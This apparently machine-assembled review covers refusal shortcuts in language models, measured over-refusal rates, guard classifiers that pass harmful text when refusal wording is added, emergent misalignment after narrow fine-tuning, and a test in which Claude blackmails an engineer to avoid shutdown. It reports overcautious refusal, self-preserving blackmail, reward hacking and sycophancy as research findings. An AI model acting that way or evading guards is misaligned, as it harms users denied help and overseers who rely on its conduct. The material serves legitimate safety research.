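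People tend to assume that a rule covers what someone does but not what someone allows, yet many assume that it binds everyone. A general preference for simplicity has trouble explaining why they read rules narrowly in one respect and broadly in the other. Learned expectations about what a rule covers can differ from those about whom it binds, depending on the rules a person has encountered.

Ayars and Nichols's method could help to settle whether the lean towards "everyone" comes from an expectation about rules or from a fixed preference for shorter rules. Participants would first learn three rules that each bind a single group, and then see four violations on a new island. The training should reduce the lean if it comes from an expectation, but not if it comes from a fixed preference.

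## Language models that learn to refuse on surface cues

People can correct a rule that is too broad or too narrow by thinking about its purpose. Language models learn to refuse harmful requests largely from examples, which can show that a request should be refused without showing why. A model may then learn to refuse requests worded like the examples. Such a model will refuse some harmless requests because they contain a suspicious word (over-refusal), and it may answer harmful requests that are worded differently (under-refusal).

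Over-refusal became a research topic of its own with benchmarks such as XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024), which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) reports that Röttger and colleagues attributed over-refusal to "lexical overfitting", in which models react to particular words instead of the meaning of the request. Results on a second benchmark, OR-Bench, showed a strong tendency for models that refuse more harmful requests to refuse more harmless ones too.

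### How refusal training leaves room for a shortcut

Developers usually teach refusal to a model that already answers questions. They collect harmful requests, pair each one with a refusal, and train the model further on these pairs, which is called fine-tuning. They often mix in harmless requests with ordinary answers so that the model stays useful. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training minimises as

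loss = α × (error on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (error on harmless requests)

where the error is larger when the model gives the desired response a lower probability. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. If it is 1, the model learns from refusals alone.

The bias toward simple rules comes from the training process, since nothing in this formula rewards simplicity. By contrast, Goodman and colleagues' rule learner has a prior that penalises every extra symbol, and MaxSynth counts the literals in a program. Training changes the network's weights in small steps, each of which reduces the loss a little. Nearly every step strengthens the network's reliance on a cue that appears in most of the harmful examples and few of the harmless ones. Harmful intent is harder to learn because it depends on how the parts of a request fit together.

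Once a model has a shortcut that works, training does little to replace it. When the model is learning a simple choice between refusing and answering, the correction after each example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability it already gives to the right choice. If a surface cue raises p from 0.5 to 0.99, the correction becomes 50 times smaller, even though the model may have learned nothing about harm.

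The training examples determine which shortcuts a model can learn. If every example is a refusal, refusing everything fits the data perfectly. A logic program learned only from examples of forbidden acts makes the same mistake when its shortest rule forbids everything. So a bias towards simple solutions doesn't make a language model permissive in general, although a model with no refusal training will answer most requests.

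### Harmless rewrites of harmful requests

Xue and colleagues tested whether the harmless parts of harmful requests become cues for refusal, which they call refusal triggers. One of their examples is a request for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as real customers. Making a video and asking for help are harmless, but in the training data both come just before a refusal.

To isolate the triggers, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remove the harmful content from each training request and keep everything else. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally and securely. They submitted each rewrite to GPT-4o and tried again if it didn't answer. GPT-4o then produced three more versions of each rewrite, each less similar to the original. The last version of the filing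 cabinet request was just about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

The table shows how often a version of Meta's Llama 3 refused these harmless requests. This version's safety training had already been removed, so it refused very little at first. In the last column, the training data also included general harmless requests, with α at 0.2.

| Harmless request | Before training (%) | Trained on harmful examples alone (%) | Harmless examples added (%) |
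|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite of a training request | 3.63 | 100.00 | 71.37 |
| Same content in new words | 3.23 | 100.00 | 70.56 |
| Up to one detail dropped | 3.21 | 99.60 | 64.26 |
| Any number of details dropped | 2.01 | 96.39 | 45.38 |

The last column is better evidence for triggers than the 100%, because a model that has seen only refusals may refuse almost anything. In the last column, the model could no longer fit its training data by refusing everything, and it refused less often as the requests moved away from the training examples. It still refused 45% of the most distant versions, compared with 2% before training.

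Xue and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Llama 2 after training on harmful examples alone. They gave it everyday requests from a collection called Koala and compared its activity on each one with its activity on the triggers. The activity was more similar for requests it refused than for those it answered. This fits their explanation, although the similarity may not have caused the refusals.

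### Why 248 examples helped more than 22,000

If models refuse whatever resembles their harmful examples, the most useful harmless examples should be those that resemble the harmful ones closely. Xue and colleagues compared two sets of harmless training data. One was Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions and answers, from which they used about 22,000. The other was a set of just 248 examples made from the refusal triggers. These are the results for the same version of Llama 3:

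| Test | Before training (%) | With Alpaca (%) | With 248 matched examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests refused** | | | |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.83 | 99.85 | 59.21 |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10 | 96 | 56 |
| Koala, everyday requests | 5 | 57.22 | 21.11 |
| GSM8K, school maths | 0 | 95.75 | 0.99 |
| SQL-1K, database code | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| **Harmful requests answered** | | | |
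| SORRY-Bench | 85.71 | 1.36 | 7.95 |
| HEx-PHI | 84.55 | 0 | 2.12 |

With Alpaca, the model refused 98.64% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench and 99.85% of the harmless ones in OR-Bench's hard subset, so on these tests it hardly distinguished between the two. Checking only the harmful requests would have made it look very safe. With the matched examples, it refused 92% of the harmful requests and 59% of the hard harmless ones, which is still a lot of over-refusal but a clear difference between the two kinds of request. A second model, a version of Qwen 2.5, followed the same pattern. With Alpaca, it refused 99.55% of the requests on both tests.

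The model trained with Alpaca refused nearly all school maths problems, which is odd because they don't resemble harmful requests. Xue and colleagues point out that words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute" sound dangerous but are ordinary in database code, but that doesn't explain why it refused maths problems. Perhaps the model had learned to answer only requests that looked like Alpaca's and to refuse everything else, which would be a form of residual prohibition. The matched examples would prevent this, because they are so similar in style to the harmful ones that the model couldn't use style to tell them apart.

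Whether the model refused maths problems also depended on the training method. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward, the model trained with Alpaca refused no maths problems but still refused 98.48% of OR-Bench's hard requests. So over-refusing requests that resemble harmful ones seems to be the more general result.

The matched examples made the model somewhat more willing to answer harmful requests. On SORRY-Bench, the share it answered rose from 1.36% with Alpaca to 7.95%, and under reinforcement learning it rose from 8.22% to 25.33%. Xue and colleagues also tried the more distant rewrites as the harmless examples. With the most distant rewrites, refusals on Koala rose from 21.11% to 60.34%, and harmful answers on SORRY-Bench fell from 7.95% to 4.23%.

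The paper states that the matched examples bring refusals below their level before training, but in its main experiment, Llama 3's refusals rose on all five harmless tests. The scoring is also weak because it relies on surface cues, identifying refusals by phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". A refusal worded differently counts as an answer, and a helpful reply that includes such a phrase counts as a refusal.

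### Training on reasons instead of refusals

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, changed the refusals that a model learns from, whereas matched examples change the requests. A typical refusal in a training set starts with a stock statement, such as "I'm unable to assist with that request", and then gives a reason. Kim and Kim made versions of the same training set with only the statement, only the reason, or both. In a further version, the reason explicitly named the act, for example by stating that counterfeiting money is illegal.

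They fine-tuned four base models, which had no earlier training as assistants, on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples. Another language model judged the responses and didn't count partial refusals or overly cautious replies as answers. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. XSTest and OKTest contain harmless requests that sound harmful, and the other two contain harmful requests.

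| Refusals in the training data | XSTest answered (%) | OKTest answered (%) | AdvBench answered (%) | MaliciousInstruct answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and reason | 39 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| Statement only | 48 | 44 | 3 | 2 |
| Reason only | 71 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| Reason that names the act | 80 | 72 | 4 | 5 |

The model trained on statements and reasons refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, on the grounds that it might cause harm or damage. The model trained on reasons alone gave instructions for the balloon, but both models refused to explain how to blow up a house.

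Giving a reason for a refusal narrows down what was wrong with the request. If the response to a question about counterfeit money is only "I can't help with that", the model could link the refusal to any word in the question, including "make" or "money". A reason that mentions counterfeiting points to the part that matters. It helps the model in roughly the way that a rule's purpose helps people decide how far the rule extends.

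However, part of the effect doesn't come from refusing. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before each reason in the reasons-only training set, the share of XSTest requests that the model answered fell from 71% to 44%, almost as low as with a real refusal statement. With 15 different refusal statements instead of a fixed one, the model answered 55%. A fixed opening probably makes the shortcut easier to learn, because the network only has to recognise that a request looks like one from the safety examples, produce the usual opening, and continue in the usual way.

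To find which words the models relied on, Kim and Kim removed words from requests and measured how much each model's prediction of its own first word changed. They then inspected 79 XSTest requests by hand. For the model trained on reasons alone, the most influential words were relevant to the meaning of the request in 78 cases. For the model trained on statements and reasons, they were relevant in only seven cases, risky-sounding in 48, and words with little meaning in 24.

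A further experiment tied the refusal statement to single words. Kim and Kim chose five words and made a training set for each. In each set, the refusal statement appeared only in responses to requests containing that set's word, about 51 of the 256 responses. They then asked the models 50 harmless questions about each word. The third column of the table is an average over the four models whose refusal statements were tied to the other words.

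| Word in the question | No refusal statements (% answered) | Statements tied to other words (% answered) | Statements tied to this word (% answered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80 | 83 | 70 |
| kill | 82 | 82.5 | 76 |
| money | 60 | 42 | 36 |
| steal | 64 | 65.5 | 52 |
| shoot | 88 | 88.5 | 72 |

Each model answered fewer questions about its own word. The largest drop was for "money", from 60% to 36%, but most of it was not specific to that word, because tying the statement to any of the other words lowered the figure for "money" to 42%. The word-specific effect was about three questions out of 50 for "money" and "kill", and between six and eight for the other three words. The results for those three are better evidence that a few dozen stock refusals can attach to a single word.

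Training on reasons alone made the models slightly less safe. Llama 3.1 answered 6% of the requests in MaliciousInstruct instead of 2%, and Mistral 7B answered 6% instead of none. On four benchmarks that include disguised harmful requests, the two kinds of training gave almost the same results, with averages of 20% and 21% for Llama.

The same difference appeared without fine-tuning. When Kim and Kim put a few example conversations in the prompt instead, Llama answered 81% of XSTest if the examples gave only reasons and 52% if they also included refusal statements. The prompt doesn't change the network's weights, so fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation. Models also continue patterns they find in a prompt, and a stock refusal is an easy one to continue.

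### Guards that treat refusal wording as a sign of safety

Many AI services use a second model, called a guard, to check requests and responses for harmful content. Guards can learn shortcuts too, and *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) studies one that makes them too lenient.

The problem starts in the training data. Developers often get safe responses to harmful requests from models with safety training, which tend to refuse, and harmful responses from models without it, which tend to comply. Nearly every refusal in the data is therefore labelled harmless. Feng and colleagues examined WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset with 21,286 responses to harmful requests. All of its 10,651 refusals are labelled harmless. In a second dataset, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful.

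A guard can fit such data almost perfectly by treating refusal wording as proof that a response is safe, but harmful responses can contain refusal wording too. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding refusal wording to harmful responses without changing the rest. In one test, the guard trained on WildGuardMix correctly flagged 67% of the original harmful responses, but passed more than half of those once they included refusal wording. Adding neutral sentences instead hardly ever changed its classification.

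Several guards whose developers haven't published their training data had the same weakness, and smaller guards were usually more affected than larger ones from the same family. Two guards trained on a more varied dataset were largely unaffected. The safe responses in that dataset include plain refusals, explanations of the harm and offers of other help, so no single phrasing marks a response as safe. These guards differ from the others in more than their data, but the result is consistent with the over-refusal experiments, in which more varied refusals and better matched examples weakened the shortcut.

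Feng and colleagues also reduced this failure without retraining, by finding and suppressing a small number of components inside each network that carried the shortcut. Across seven guards, the average failure rate fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, and the guards still recognised genuine refusals about as well as before.

A shortcut can make a model too strict or too lenient, depending on which label the cue goes with in the training data. A chat model refuses too much because suspicious words go with refusals in its training data. In a guard model's training data, refusal wording goes with the label "harmless", so the guard lets too much through.

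### How one shortcut causes both errors

A model can also be too strict and too lenient at the same time. Suppose a model scores each request by how closely it resembles the harmful training examples, and refuses if the score exceeds a threshold. Scores for harmless requests follow a bell curve with an average of 0, and scores for harmful requests follow one with an average of 2. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1.

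| Cue the model uses | Threshold | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance (averages 2 apart) | 0 | 50% | 2.3% |
| Resemblance (averages 2 apart) | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| Resemblance (averages 2 apart) | 2 | 2.3% | 50% |
| A better cue (averages 4 apart) | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

At a threshold of 1, the model refuses harmless requests that look like the examples as often as it answers harmful requests that don't. Moving the threshold makes one error less common and the other more common. Reducing both errors requires a cue that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

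This would explain the link that OR-Bench found between safety and over-refusal. If most models use similar cues and differ mainly in how cautious they are, models that refuse a larger share of harmful requests will also refuse a larger share of harmless ones. The experiments with small models came closer to the last row of the table. With reasons in place of refusal statements, Llama's answer rate rose by 32 percentage points on XSTest's harmless requests and by at most 4 points on the harmful ones.

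Measured error rates also depend on which requests a test includes. Benchmarks like XSTest deliberately use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so a model may refuse many of them but very few harmless requests in ordinary use. A test whose harmful requests are worded much like the training examples will underestimate how often the model answers harmful requests in unfamiliar wording.

The wording of some requests doesn't show whether the person means harm. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, published in August 2025, gives the example of a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from someone planning a celebration or building a bomb. OpenAI's approach, introduced with GPT-5, trains the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits on what the answer contains, instead of training it to decide which requests to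 answer and which to refuse. A model trained this way depends less on guessing intent from the wording. OpenAI reports that the approach improved both safety and helpfulness, especially for questions with both harmless and harmful uses.

### Refusal rates in current models

Developers now publish refusal rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Over-refusal has been rare in Anthropic's tests for some time. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, refused 0.23% of harmless requests about sensitive topics, compared with 0.05% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5 responded safely to 99.78% of harmful requests.

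The system cards from 2026 describe similarly low over-refusal but more variation in responses to harmful requests:

- Claude Mythos Preview (April) gave a harmless response to 97.84% of harmful requests, according to *Section 8*, an outside summary of its system card. That leaves about 2.2% with an unsafe response, and is 1.4 percentage points worse than Claude Opus 4.6.
- Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June) had "very low rates of over-refusal", as Anthropic put it.
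- Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, and Anthropic also reports a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests.
- Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) rarely refused harmless requests, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt, which the developer adds before the conversation, improved its responses.

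Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it announced on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Results also vary by type of task. On cybersecurity coding tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. We would expect this pattern if the developer had mostly moved the refusal threshold.

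The experiments by Xue and colleagues and by Kim and Kim produced far higher rates, but they used small models, brief training and tests full of misleading wording. Their results show how a shortcut can arise but are a poor guide to how often current products refuse.

On the other hand, a model's own refusal rate can greatly understate how often its users are turned away. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has more safeguards, including classifiers that block risky exchanges about biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic ran the refusal tests for the September system card on Mythos 5.1, which has fewer of these safeguards, so the low over-refusal rate leaves out some of what Fable's classifiers block.

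Outside testers of Fable 5 got very different figures. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused about 35% of the long tasks in the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. Vals AI, a company that tests models, found that the model refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. In many of these cases, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

Anthropic later relaxed some of these limits. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring riskier fields such as virology and toxicology. According to the September system card, the cybersecurity classifiers will continue to block some harmless requests because Anthropic wants a wider safety margin while it improves them. These refusals are partly deliberate, so they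 aren't good evidence that the classifiers rely on shortcuts.

Independent tests now score both errors, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, together. The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), launched on December 1, combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives more weight to the first. Without the second, a model that refused everything would get the top score. The index includes a version of OR-Bench, and it tests harmless requests about the same types of harm as the harmful ones, so a model can't do well just by recognising a dangerous topic. For now, it covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out areas such as bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the right response depends more on judgement or context.

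## How far a norm spreads after fine-tuning

A model that refuses a request because of one suspicious word is applying a rule too broadly. Fine-tuning can also cause much larger errors of scope. Models trained on bad conduct in one subject often behave badly in many others, while models trained on good conduct in particular situations often improve only in those situations. A preference for simple solutions may explain the first finding, but it isn't clear that it can also explain the second.

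### From bad medical advice to bad conduct in general

Betley and colleagues discovered the first effect in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 preregistered questions. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

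Turner, Soligo and colleagues then produced the same effect by training models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Later in 2025, Soligo and colleagues looked for what these models had in common. They took a misaligned model's average internal activity during misaligned answers and subtracted its average during aligned answers. The result is a direction in the space of possible activity. Directions from models trained on different subjects mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

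Their 2026 paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, asks why the models don't just learn to give bad medical advice. To find out whether such a narrow solution exists, Soligo and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective:

loss = error on the bad medical answers + λ × (KL divergence from the original model on other subjects)

where λ sets how much a shift in the model's predictions counts. With the penalty, the model learned to give bad medical advice and behaved normally elsewhere. So the network can represent the narrow solution, but ordinary training doesn't find it.

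They then compared the two solutions and found that the general one was more efficient and more stable. It fitted the bad medical answers better when both solutions changed the network by the same amount, and its fit suffered less when they disturbed each solution. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that it uses something the model already relied on.

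### Dropping every prohibition is simpler than dropping one

Written as rules, the narrow solution is "don't give harmful advice, except about medicine", and the general solution drops both the prohibition and its exception. A learner penalized for each clause will favor the general solution, which also permits harmful financial advice, dangerous sports tips and so on.

Because every training example concerns medicine, the size principle would favour the narrower change if the model had to account for which examples it sees. But fine-tuning trains the model to predict the answers, not the questions. "Harmful advice on everything" and "harmful advice on medicine" predict the same answers to medical questions, so even a million more medical examples would not favour the narrow version. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) predicts that with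 more data, networks move from simple features to complex ones only when the better fit justifies the extra complexity, and here the narrow version fits no better than the broad one.

These models give harmful answers even to innocent questions, so they have learned to act badly as well as lost a restraint. Missing a prohibition would only make them willing to do harm when asked. A preference for few rules explains why the change is broad, but not why the models praise dictators, since a model with no rules would have no particular reason to do so.

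### What "simple" means for a network

Soligo and colleagues measured simplicity by the size of the change to the network, which isn't the same as the length of a rule in English. For example, suppose a model starts with log-odds of −4 for a harmful answer, or about 2%, and training raises them to +4, or about 98%, on medical questions. The model can use two internal features, one that represents a harmful adviser and is active on every question, and another that is active only on medical questions. If training starts with both weights at zero, each small step changes a feature's weight in proportion to that feature's strength.

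| Strength of general and medical features | Harmful answers outside medicine | Squared size of the change | Squared size if confined to medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 32 | 64 |
| 3 and 1 | 96% | 6.4 | 64 |
| 1 and 3 | 4% | 6.4 | 7.1 |

The two rules are equally long in every row. In the second row, the general solution has a small penalty because the model already has a strong feature for it, and the penalty for confining the change to medicine is ten times as large. In the third row, the medical feature is stronger and the change stays mostly within medicine.

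The philosophical paper *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that a model's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, so the choice of language is part of the learner's bias. For a fine-tuned network, much of that language comes from pretraining.

### A ready-made character

Several researchers think the strong general feature is a character, or persona. A model has read text by reckless and malicious people, so it can treat bad advice as evidence about who is speaking. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests that models may infer properties of the process that produced their training data. This could explain the security-course result, in which the same code implied a different author.

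Nadaf looked for such a structure in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model identical answers, preceded by an instruction that described the speaker as either dangerously reckless or careful. The resulting differences in the model's internal activity overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects. Removing this part of the activity throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random part with the same number of dimensions changed nothing. When Nadaf added the reckless part to the original model's activity, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

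Removing the structure also eliminated the narrow bad conduct that the training was meant to teach. The experiment therefore shows that this model needed the structure to learn from the data in the usual way, but it doesn't show that the model would have learned a narrow rule without it. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the security-course contrast in the judged answers. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

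Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona account. They measured how close 822 test prompts were to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activity. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. An instruction to play an evil character produced no such pattern, and they argue that a wholesale switch of persona should not depend on distance. (They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer, so −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts a single answer.)

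They also found that not all the models share the same direction. The directions for models trained on medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Suppressing the insecure-code direction in the medical model made that model more misaligned. This is evidence against a single feature controlling all bad conduct, although a model could still have several broad features, each strong for certain kinds of request.

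### Where the spread stops

The form of a request seems to limit the spread more than its subject does. When Li and colleagues kept the content of the training data but changed its format, turning advice into code or code into advice, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested the effects of subject and task separately. They crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), and fine-tuned a model on bad conduct in each of the 12 combinations. Misalignment usually spread easily from one subject to another but less easily from one task to another. However, it spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do.

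This may be partly because some prompts leave more room for misaligned answers than others. It is hard to write a harmful summary of a mathematical passage that still makes sense, and Askin and colleagues found more misalignment on prompts that left more room for it. But the same pattern appeared in an artificial language where every task had two sensible kinds of answer, one of which the researchers labelled "misaligned". Every task there left equal room for misalignment, so differences in room can't be the whole explanation.

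Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, and low-rank training, which restricts the form of the change, are common ways to keep a network simple. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested both and found that neither did much to narrow the spread. Across five models, the rate of unsafe answers inside the training subject predicted the rate outside it, and changing the usual settings mostly shifted both rates together without altering that relationship. Weaker training reduced the spread, but mainly because the model also learned less of the trained behaviour.

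Restricting which layers could change helped limit the spread. A behavior's rate on other topics rises in a straight line with its rate on the training topic once both rates are converted to standard deviations on a bell curve, where 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. For models trained on bad medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. Suppose 16% of the do-it-yourself answers are unsafe, and unsafe medical answers then rise from 50% to 84%. The do-it-yourself figure would rise to 36% with the first slope and 26% with the second. So a general preference for small changes doesn't determine the spread by itself. The spread also depends on which of the network's representations the change can use. Sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, spread almost completely whichever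 layers were trained.

### Good conduct that stays where it was taught

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the second finding. The test puts a Claude model in charge of a task in a fictional company and gives it a tempting way to misbehave, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these cases.

The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training the model on about 10,000 similar cases in which the assistant behaves well, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated answers with an extra instruction that encouraged the assistant to think about its ethics, and left that instruction out of the training data. The assistant behaved equally well in both sets, but in the second it also explained its reasons.

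| Added training data | Size (million tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar cases, good conduct | about 30 | 15% |
| Similar cases, good conduct with ethical reasoning | about 30 | about 3% |
| The same, more cases | about 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

The last dataset looks least like the test. In it, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, with no tools and nothing of its own at stake. Training on it still matched the best result with 1/28 of the data. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a separate automated audit of general misbehaviour, whereas training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on such audits. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on cases like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved more often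 than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

The advice worked because of its content as well as its unfamiliar setting. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%, even though the dilemmas were of the same kind. Explaining a rule's purpose also helps people decide how far it extends, and training on reasons made refusals less dependent on single words. But the rewritten answers may have differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reasons.

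The problem may be wider. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement from experience at one company, but the team investigates these failures and studies what happens inside the company's models.

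Some fixes do carry over to tests they weren't developed on. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and in audits with longer conversations. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have ruled out fixes that worked on only one.

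Askin and colleagues found an even clearer exception. They took models that had become misaligned and trained them on good conduct in a single combination of subject and task. Training on almost any combination reduced misalignment on a broad test to nearly zero. So good conduct can spread widely when the training restores something the model had before the harmful fine-tuning. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, were trying to teach Claude how to behave in a setting that its earlier safety training, mostly ordinary chat, had hardly covered.

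### Does one account cover both?

Both findings could arise because fine-tuning makes the simplest change that fits the data, given the features the model already has. For bad medical advice, the simplest change uses a general feature, as in the second row of the calculation. For good conduct in blackmail scenarios, it might use a feature that detects such scenarios, as in the third row. Training on reasons would then help because the model can't predict them well from the scenario alone, so training has to strengthen features that represent the ethics of the case.

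This account is too easy to fit to any result, though, because we can wait to see whether a behaviour spreads and then say that the general or the narrow solution was easier to learn. Soligo and colleagues avoided this problem for bad advice by measuring how easy each solution was to learn. Nobody seems to have done the same for good conduct in Claude, so the account remains a guess there.

Kutasov and colleagues suggest instead that the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when safety training doesn't cover a situation. Claude may read the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continue it as science fiction often would. Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had another name. They also trained a base model on stories about well-behaved AIs, then gave it the same general chat training as a comparison model. The stories reduced misbehaviour even though they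 weren't about blackmail. A larger set of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

The training context also affects how far a behaviour spreads, even for a morally neutral behaviour. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained models to mention goblins under various system prompts. The habit spread to other prompts when trained under "You are a helpful assistant", but not when trained under some more unusual prompts. Across four behaviours and 15 prompts, behaviours spread more widely when the training prompt kept the model closer to its default persona. The correlation between distance from that persona and narrowness of spread was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for another. "Mention goblins" is the same rule under every prompt, so its length can't explain the difference.

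They also tested this by training a model, before teaching it the new behaviour, to answer under a playful prompt as it would by default. This reduced the gap in flattery rates between the training prompt and other prompts from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points. Matching the playful prompt to other personas narrowed the gap less, to between 11 and 14 points. This is evidence that the default persona plays a particular role, although some of the effect came from the extra training itself.

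A less interesting explanation is that the two kinds of training require different amounts of change from the model. Claude already behaved well in 78% of the test cases, so a good outcome carried only about 0.36 bits of information (−log₂ 0.78). If an aligned model gives harmful medical advice 1% of the time, each harmful example carries about 6.6 bits, or 18 times as much. Training on the harmful data would then change the model much more, and in Mukherjee and colleagues' results, stronger learning within the training subject goes with more spread outside it. The answers with ethical reasoning were also less like what Claude would have written without the extra instruction, so Claude had more to learn from them.

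### An experiment to separate the explanations

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to control what the model learns in pretraining. Askin and colleagues did much of this by training a small model from scratch on their artificial language. They aligned it on one kind of answer in every subject and task, then misaligned it in one combination of subject and task. They also varied how common misaligned examples were in pretraining and found that, for a hard task, more of these examples made misalignment spread further.

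The next step would be to keep the number of misaligned examples fixed and vary whether they appear in the same documents. In a "linked" world, each pretraining document would contain several examples, either all aligned or all misaligned, so a bad answer in one subject would predict bad answers in the others. In an "unlinked" world, each document would mix good and bad answers at random. The researchers would then teach good conduct to a misaligned model and bad conduct to an aligned one, using one subject and task each time. Each model would start with the same probability of giving the answers it was about to be taught.

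| Explanation | Linked compared with unlinked pretraining | Good compared with bad conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter rules win, whatever the model already represents | Same spread | Same spread |
| The model reuses features from pretraining | More spread in the linked world | Same spread |
| Bad examples merely push harder | Same spread | Same spread here, but unequal if the starting probabilities differ |
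| Bad conduct is inherently easier to generalise | Same spread | Bad conduct spreads more |

A second run with unequal starting probabilities would distinguish the first explanation from the third. In both worlds, the researchers should also train a narrow solution with a KL penalty and compare its efficiency and stability with those of the general solution. If linked pretraining makes the general solution more efficient, and that efficiency predicts how far the norm spreads, then simplicity and pretraining would be two parts of one explanation.

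In the artificial language, "good" and "bad" are only labels, so the last row could be true of real conduct even if the small models showed no difference. Testing this with real language would require a larger model, trained from scratch on text in which careless doctors are no more likely than careful ones to give bad financial advice.

A KL penalty can also limit the spread in practice. Zhao and colleagues used a version that keeps a model close to its original persona during reinforcement learning. Under every prompt they tested, it cut reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, from 42–55% to at most 0.2%, and the model still became more accurate. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five defences, including a KL penalty, prevent broad misalignment while letting the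 model learn the narrow behaviour. Mixing in general training examples worked best overall, provided the researchers chose examples to which an aligned model and a misaligned one assign very different probabilities. Such examples give the model evidence of where the new behaviour should stop, which medical questions alone cannot provide.

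## What missed and invented prohibitions cost

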